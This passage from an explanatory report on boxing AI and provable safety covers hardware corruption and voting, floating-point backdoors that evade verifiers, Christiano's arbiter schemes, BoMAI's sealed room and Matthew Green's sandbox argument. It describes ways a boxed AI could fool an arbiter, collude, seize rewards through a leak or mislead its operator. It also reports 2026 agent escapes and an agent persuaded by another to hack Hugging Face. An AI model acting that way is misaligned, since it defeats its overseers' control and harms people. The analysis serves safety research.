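An obvious precaution is to run three copies of the program on separate machines and accept the answer that at least two of them give. If each copy has a 6 per cent chance of error, independently of the others, the vote can go wrong only if two or three copies fail:

```
exactly two copies fail      3 × 0.06² × 0.94   =  0.0102
all three copies fail        0.06³              =  0.0002
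total                                           ≈  0.01
```

The chance of a wrong result falls from 6 per cent to about 1 per cent. It is even lower if the failed copies give different wrong answers, because the voter can then detect that no two answers agree and stop.

Voting helps only if each copy is usually right. At ByteDance's rate, a run of 3 million GPU-hours has about a 79 per cent chance of at least one silent error. With three such runs and a single vote at the end, the chance that at least two contain an error is 88 per cent, which is higher than the chance of an error in a single run.

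The solution is to vote after every small step and overwrite the copy that disagrees. If the run has a million steps, each copy has about a 1.5 in a million chance of an error at each step. The chance that two copies ever fail at the same step is then about 7 in a million.

All of this assumes that the copies fail independently. Suppose one percentage point of the 6 per cent comes from a cause that affects every copy in the same way, such as a design flaw or a bug in the program. Three copies then reduce the chance of error to 1.7 per cent and five to 1.1 per cent, but no number of copies can bring it below 1 per cent. Machines bought together may also wear out together, which makes it more likely that two are defective at once. They would still have to make the same mistake at the same step to win the vote.

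Running three copies also takes three times as much computation as running one. *Silent Data Corruption Protection through Efficient Task Replication* (2026) describes a scheme that needs less computation because it runs only two copies. If the final results differ, it compares records of the two runs to find where they diverged and reruns only the parts that the error may have affected.

Lei and colleagues' system does even less extra work. Part of it checks matrix multiplication, the main operation in a neural network, by using row totals. In this small example, each number on the right comes from multiplying a row of the first table by a column of the second:

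```
1  2       5  6       19  22       row total  41
3  4   ×   7  8   =   43  50       row total  93
```

A shorter calculation gives the same totals. The rows of the second table add up to 11 and 15, and 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 is 41, while 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 is 93. If a faulty GPU returned 21 instead of 22, the first total would be 40 instead of 41, which would reveal the error.

Ordinary rounding also causes small mismatches, so the system keeps its totals to a higher precision and repeats a suspicious calculation before reporting a fault. Together, this and other checks slowed training by only 0.86 per cent. In a test on eight faulty machines, the system detected all eight, while the manufacturer's diagnostic software detected two. *TrainSDC* (2026) reports a less successful detector, which caught 71 per cent of the faults that researchers inserted into one small language model and 63 per cent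 in another.

### Exact arithmetic and machine arithmetic

Voting is no help if every copy correctly computes something other than what the proof describes. Proofs about neural networks usually treat the parameters as exact numbers with unlimited digits, but computers round. The common 32-bit format keeps only 24 binary digits, so adding 1 to 2^24 (16,777,216) has no effect:

```
                         (2^24 + 1) − 2^24
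exact arithmetic                 1
64-bit arithmetic                1
32-bit arithmetic                0
```

The processor rounds as its specification requires, so no hardware has failed here. The order of additions also affects rounding, and it can vary between processors or even between two runs on the same processor.

Researchers have used this gap to defeat proofs of robustness. An image-recognition network is robust around a given picture if no sufficiently small change to the picture alters the label the network gives it. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) searched efficiently for inputs that broke this guarantee in a network that a verification program had certified. They found that many such programs model rounding inaccurately.

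More careful verification programs account for rounding, but only to make sure that their own calculations correctly bound the exact answer. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) proved in *No Soundness in the Real World* that this is not enough, because a real computer's answer may lie outside those bounds. They also built networks that demonstrate this.

They took a small network that recognises handwritten digits and added an artificial neuron that computes the sum above. Its output shows whether the computer is using 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic. They connected the neuron to a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that makes the network give wrong labels. In one version, the network labelled 98.11 per cent of test pictures correctly with 64-bit arithmetic but 0.11 per cent with 32-bit. Another version was accurate with 32-bit arithmetic and failed with 64-bit.

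Three more backdoors responded to the order of additions. One of them stayed inactive when a graphics processor handled pictures in groups of ten, but ruined the results when the same software handled them one at a time. Szász and colleagues then ran ten set-ups of well-known verification programs on 100 pictures to see which would detect the backdoors:

| What triggers the backdoor | Did it activate in tests? | Set-ups that detected it |
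|---|---|---|
| Precision of the arithmetic | Yes | 0 of 10 |
| Order of additions, easiest to detect | Yes | 10 of 10 |
| Order of additions, harder | Yes | 4 of 10 |
| Order of additions, hardest | No | 0 of 10 |

They attribute the four successes in the third row to luck, since nothing in those programs guarantees that they cover every possible order.

Someone had to plant these backdoors, so the experiment doesn't show that an honestly built network is likely to fail this badly by accident. The result is more worrying for schemes like Tegmark and Omohundro's, in which an untrusted AI may write the program that people verify. An honest designer can often leave a margin for rounding error. In exact arithmetic, the heater network's power never exceeds 1, and the danger starts above 1.1, while 32-bit rounding changes numbers of that size by less than a millionth.

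A more thorough solution is to prove the result for the arithmetic the computer actually uses. Szász and colleagues didn't build a verifier that does this, and they expect it to require an impractical amount of computation unless the computer always adds in the same known order. Meeting that condition need not slow the computer much. Zheng and colleagues report that making training deterministic at ByteDance changed the time per step by less than 0.01 per cent, which supports Dalrymple's expectation that determinism would add little overhead.

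### Which errors could make a safe AI harmful

Some hardware errors stop the program. In one case from Zheng and colleagues, a GPU made an error while sorting data into groups, and the program crashed when it tried to split the data into pieces of impossible sizes. The program's engineers suspected a software bug. A crash is harmless if the AI can safely stop, but an AI that is balancing a power grid may not be able to.

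Many errors don't cause a crash. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) reports that GPU faults led to about 28,000 hangs or detected errors and 25,000 silently wrong outputs. Only about 1 per cent of the wrong values were infinite or "not a number", which are the easiest for software to detect. At ByteDance, 15 of the 18 incidents caused no visible failure.

The usual result of a silent error is a slightly different model. Ma and colleagues obtained 15 servers that a cloud company had withdrawn for silent corruption, and ran the same training on each of them and on a healthy server. When they trained models from scratch, the parameters gradually drifted apart, but the standard measure of progress looked almost identical. They also trained an existing model further on multiple-choice questions, and most of the faulty servers produced a model about as accurate as the healthy server's.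 Where a faulty server's model gave different answers from the healthy server's, it usually did so on about 5 per cent of questions. Changing the order of the training data on a healthy server changed the answers to 6.7 per cent of questions.

One server did much worse. Its errors disrupted training just before the end, and the resulting model got every question wrong. People would quickly notice that such a model is useless. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) found that repeating the latest training step could effectively limit the damage from faults they inserted, if a detector flagged the step in time.

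An error is most dangerous if it changes a number that the AI's whole behaviour depends on. Dalrymple thought the "absolute worst" case would be a flipped sign bit in the goals of an AI that plans. Suppose an AI scores three actions at 5, 1 and −8 and chooses the highest. If an error reverses the signs, the scores become −5, −1 and 8, and the AI chooses the action it should most avoid. Real hardware does make sign errors. Lei and colleagues repeated one multiplication about 920,000 times on a faulty GPU, and the wrong results included a large number with the wrong sign. Neither they nor Zheng and colleagues report an error that reversed an AI's goals.

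A random bit flip is unlikely to turn a large neural network's safe behaviour into harmful behaviour. If the network has 175 billion parameters of 16 bits each, the chance of hitting any particular bit is 1 in 2.8 trillion, and the network's goals probably don't depend on a single parameter. If one silent error in 10,000 could cause this change, an AI running on 1,000 GPUs would become harmful about once in 2,200 years. But nobody has measured that fraction, and a defect that keeps corrupting the same calculation is more dangerous than a single random flip.

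Small programs that make important decisions are more exposed. One wrong comparison could let the drone fly above 100 metres, and one flipped bit could reverse an arbiter's verdict. Designers can guard against the flipped bit by storing "approved" as a particular 64-bit pattern and "not approved" as the same pattern with every bit inverted, and treating anything else as a refusal. That doesn't help if the processor computes the wrong decision before storing it. But these programs are small enough to repeat on different kinds of hardware, even if doing the same for the whole AI would be impractical.

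## Whether solving one problem would solve the other

An arbiter has to be right about everything it lets out of a box, and the best way to ensure that is to prove it correct. People who box an untrusted AI therefore need some of the methods that others hope to use on the AI itself. But an arbiter can be a short program with a simple specification, so proving it correct is far easier than proving a capable AI safe. The two problems are separable because boxing an AI doesn't require a complete solution to the problem of building a provably safe one.

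### A safe AI designed inside a box

Christiano's plan of 2010 was to have Hal, an untrusted AI in an encrypted box, design an AI that an arbiter could certify as friendly. If this worked, anyone who could contain an AI could obtain a safe one as well. In the discussion below *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, Yudkowsky pointed out that the plan is needed only if three things are true at the same time:

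1. People can prove that a mind is friendly even if a hostile superintelligence built it.
2. People can build a hostile superintelligence.
3. People can't build a friendly AI directly.

He thought the probability of ever being in this situation was "very low". One commenter defended him by arguing that nobody built space suits for horses because, by the time people could reach the Moon, they could also build electric rovers. Similarly, the commenter argued, people who understood friendliness well enough to check a hostile AI's design could produce their own.

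Another commenter answered that the analogy doesn't fit. Electric vehicles were always likely to come before Moon landings, but Yudkowsky himself had warned for years that people could learn to build a powerful AI long before they could make one friendly. Christiano thought it very unlikely that a friendly AI could be built before a hostile one. He added that he and Yudkowsky might both be right, "and then we are in trouble".

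Christiano's main reply was that the superintelligence could write the proof, and checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. Claude's machine-checked proofs support him on this, but people already knew how to state what Claude had to prove. Christiano accepted that stating friendliness precisely enough for a proof would be extremely hard. One sceptical commenter said the difficulty lies in "choosing the axioms" rather than in proving the theorems.

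Another commenter suggested a kind of proof that an arbiter could check without a full definition of friendliness. Hal would have to show that its design came from a program already known to be friendly, through changes that each preserve friendliness. This would be a good way to get a more capable AI from a safe one, but it can't supply the first safe AI, because the proof needs a friendly program to start from.

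A box could therefore save people the work of designing a safe AI and finding the proof. They would still have to write the specification themselves, and that may be the hardest part of the safety problem.

### Why the arbiter can't afford a false approval

Suppose an arbiter wrongly approves one unsafe design in a billion. If an honest team submits a single flawed design, the arbiter is very unlikely to approve it. But if Hal knows how the arbiter works, it can test unsafe designs on its own copy of the arbiter before it submits anything. At a million designs per second, it would expect to find one that passes in about 17 minutes.

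A commenter in the same thread made this point without the numbers, warning that a "transhuman" author would search for the cases the arbiter gets wrong.

One participant in the thread proposed using several arbiters that share no code, so that Hal would have to fool them all. Input that takes over one arbiter might also crash another and reveal the attack. A critic replied that nobody could be confident the arbiters' flaws were independent. The safest advice in the thread was never to make an arbiter "more powerful than you can verify".

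A proof checker can meet this standard because it only has to confirm that each step follows fixed rules, but a program that judges friendliness by examining an AI's behaviour probably can't.

### Asking Hal for less

In his December 2010 follow-up, *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Christiano considered easier uses of a boxed AI. These were problems whose answers a program can check, such as proving a given theorem. A theorem usually has many valid proofs, so a hostile AI could choose one that also contains a threat or a persuasive message. A filter would prevent this by checking the AI's answer and showing the keepers only whether it was valid. The keepers would then work out an answer from many such reports, using a new AI for each question.

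For example, suppose the keepers want a number from 2 to 15 that divides 91. There are two, 7 and 13, which are 0111 and 1101 in binary:

```
Can you find one that begins with 0?         yes
Can you find one that begins with 00?        no
Can you find one that begins with 010?       no
Can you find one that begins with 0110?      no
The answer must be 0111, which is 7.
```

An AI that could answer freely would choose between 7 and 13, and that choice would send the keepers one bit. Here, honest answers always lead to 7. The filter reports "yes" only after receiving a number that works, so no AI can cause a false "yes", but an AI can cause a false "no" by keeping quiet. If the first AI withholds 7, the keepers will go on to find 13.

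Christiano hoped to prevent this by rewarding each AI that supplied an answer and punishing each one that didn't. He assumed that each AI would care above all about whether somebody pressed its reward button or its punishment button first. Readers objected that the AIs might cooperate without communicating, since each could predict that the others would reason as it did. They could all withhold harmless answers, so that the keepers would end up with an answer that helps a later AI escape and reward the others. Christiano first defended the scheme, then admitted that he couldn't prove how such an AI would behave, and finally added a note saying that it "doesn't work at all."

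The scheme would fail even with a perfect filter, because it also relies on a claim about what the AIs want, which the keepers of an untrusted AI cannot establish. The risk is smaller when a problem has only one correct answer, because the AI can then choose only whether to give it.

Christiano thought answers of this kind might make friendliness far easier to achieve, but wrote that it "isn't clear" whether they would be enough. He did not think boxing was a good idea, but he studied it because people might not be able to control when a dangerous AI becomes possible.

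### A safety proof that needs a sealed room

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) proved a safety theorem that depends on a box. Their AI, BoMAI, learns to choose the actions that bring it the most reward. A very capable AI of this kind would normally have a reason to seize control of whatever supplies its rewards and to stop people from taking it back.

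BoMAI runs in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator replies with text and a reward between 0 and 1. It tries to maximise only the rewards of the current episode. The episode ends when the operator wants to leave, and BoMAI gets zero reward for any remaining steps before the door opens.

Suppose an episode has ten steps and BoMAI can earn 0.8 at each by doing its task. These are its options, the last of which exists only if the room leaks:

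```
do the task for all ten steps                10 × 0.8            =  8.0
get the door opened after two steps           2 × 0.8 + 8 × 0    =  1.6
use a leak to seize the rewards after two     2 × 0.8 + 8 × 1    =  9.6
```

A leak in the sealed room changes BoMAI's best strategy from doing its task to attacking the outside world, even though its goal stays the same. The leak has to let an effect out and back in during the episode, because BoMAI gains nothing from later changes.

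The proof is harder than this example because BoMAI has to learn how its world works. It considers many possible models of the world and acts on the one it finds most probable. In one model, its reward is the number the operator enters, and in another, it is the number in the computer's memory. Both models predict the same rewards as long as nobody tampers with the memory, so BoMAI can't learn from experience which one is right. But an AI that believed the memory model might trick the operator into having someone alter the memory after he leaves.

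Cohen and colleagues deal with this by making BoMAI favour models that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. Each extra memory cell multiplies a model's initial weight by β, a number between 0 and 1. If β is 0.1, three extra cells make the initial weight 1,000 times smaller. In a sealed room, an accurate model can save memory by treating the outside world as frozen until the door opens.

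Here, a model is "dangerous" if BoMAI's actions in it can change the current episode's rewards through the outside world. Their Space Requirements Assumption is that every dangerous model that predicts accurately enough needs more memory than the true model. From this they prove that, as β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually and permanently stops using dangerous models approaches 1.

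BoMAI's safety proof requires a box that works. The proof assumes that dangerous models need more memory than the true model. If the room has a leak that BoMAI can use to change its rewards, the true model is itself dangerous, so the assumption is false.

In *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, a forum discussion of the paper, a commenter asked whether it might be enough for the AI to believe that the box works. Such a belief could last if the AI never did anything to test it. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that, because the proof relies on the AI's predictions becoming accurate.

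Cohen and colleagues propose a room that a large company or a government could afford. The operator sits in a glass chamber inside two concrete boxes, with a near-vacuum around the chamber and another between the boxes. A metal cage around the outside blocks radio signals. The computer is in a wall, where the operator can't reach it, and he enters text by blocking laser beams. If air gets into either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the room with the operator inside. Cohen and colleagues also consider whether he could signal by moving around to block neutrinos, particles that pass through almost everything, but dismiss this because a person's body stops only about one every few years.

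BoMAI's designers also assume that nobody has tampered with the computer, which runs a formally verified operating system. Although they choose the algorithm, they may need as much from the hardware as people who box an unknown program, because the algorithm's candidate models are themselves programs, including ones that nobody would choose to run. A computer that ran them all would need protection against any that happened to exploit a hardware flaw. This risk is theoretical for now, because comparing so many models would take an impossible amount of computation.

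The theorem also covers only what happens eventually. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a follow-up, repeats that "only informal claims" are possible about the period before BoMAI becomes unambitious. Cohen and colleagues expect it to learn that an open door means no more reward, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. If they are wrong, only the room protects people during that time, as with any other boxed AI.

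Even a perfect room doesn't stop BoMAI from misleading the operator. One commenter imagined asking it whether a set of symptoms needs emergency treatment. If the correct answer is yes, BoMAI can get more reward by saying no, because a yes would make the operator leave and end its rewards. Christiano objected more generally that people would get answers that look good rather than good answers. Cohen and colleagues accept that BoMAI is rewarded for being convincing. They suggest using later episodes to ask for the best arguments against its earlier proposals, and think people can safely experiment in this way as long as the AI has no goals outside the room.

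Other safety proofs don't need a sealed room. The proof about the small heater network holds wherever the network runs, provided the computer does the arithmetic correctly. BoMAI needs the room because its goal is safe only when power over the outside world is useless to it.

### Who guards the exits of a useful box

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, argued in September 2026 that boxing useful AI agents leads back to the problem of building an AI people can trust. He was writing about that summer's escapes, which had divided opinion. Many security specialists thought the companies just needed better sandboxes and monitoring. Many alignment researchers, who work on giving AI the right goals, thought no sandbox would hold a sufficiently intelligent agent, so people had to make sure it didn't want to escape.

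Green agrees with the security specialists that the companies had contained their agents badly, so badly, he writes, that nobody can tell whether the models or the infrastructure were to blame. But he doesn't think better infrastructure will be enough, because agents are most useful when they have access to information, often from the internet. Sealing them off also spoils some tests, since an agent in a sealed environment can easily tell it's being tested.

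He quotes an engineer on OpenAI's agent security team, who says that thousands of researchers build and change the environments in which models train, and that any change can undermine the assumptions that made an environment secure. A single agent may need hundreds of tools, as well as access to other computers and the internet.

Green compares such a sandbox to a prison with impregnable walls and an open front gate, through which visitors and packages constantly pass. The walls are still useful because they force everything through the gate, but safety depends on inspecting the traffic. There is far too much traffic for people to read, so companies will have to use another AI model to inspect it, probably a cheaper and less capable one than the agent it guards. Green concludes that the sandbox is "just another version of the alignment problem".

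As weak evidence for this, he mentions that METR analysts used GPT-5.6 Sol to review records of the July attack and noted that it often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) proves under cryptographic assumptions that, for some possible models, no efficient external filter can reliably distinguish harmful inputs or outputs from harmless ones.

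Whether a box needs a warden depends on what the keepers allow through the exit:

| What the AI may send out | What can guard the exit | What the keepers must trust |
|---|---|---|
| One bit that reports whether it has proved a given theorem | A proof checker | The checker |
| A program that must keep a drone below 100 metres | A proof checker | The checker, the height rule and the drone's hardware |
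| Requests for software from a fixed list | A program that looks up each name | The lookup program and the software on the list |
| Emails, web searches and new code of any kind | People or a warden model | Their judgement of each message |

Green's argument is right about the last row. No specification separates harmful emails from harmless ones, so somebody has to judge them. In the other rows, a small verified program can handle most of the task, although an AI could still hide a message in the order of its software requests. OpenAI's package server was a much larger program and had its own internet connection.

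A warden is an easier problem than the agent it guards. It needs no tools or internet access, and its keepers can test it on known attacks. It only has to decide whether a message may leave, and it can refuse when in doubt. But as with Christiano's arbiter, a more capable agent can search for a harmful message that the warden will approve. To rule that out completely, the keepers would need something close to a proof about the warden, which is a neural network with no adequate specification.

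In October 2026, 420 scientists signed *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), which calls for both better alignment and stronger sandboxes. They want companies to disconnect models with hacking abilities from the internet by default. They propose that how much a connected model is allowed to do should depend on how well people can predict its behavior.

Working on both problems makes sense because partial progress on one can add to the protection provided by the other, as separate layers of a box do. But the two protections are not independent if the AI tries to escape only when it has found a flaw.

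Green also worries about agents that aren't trying to escape but do what anyone tells them. In the July attack, an agent that had called breaking into Hugging Face "clearly unethical" changed its mind when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. He fears that malicious instructions could spread from agent to agent through emails and shared documents, without any agent leaving its sandbox. He expects this to happen eventually even to Meta's personal agent, Muse, which runs in a container and has a separate program outside the sandbox deciding which of its actions to allow.

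An AI with good intentions may still need a box to limit the damage when someone deceives it. A provably safe AI would not need a box for this purpose if its proof covered every message it could receive and its specification stated whose instructions it may follow.
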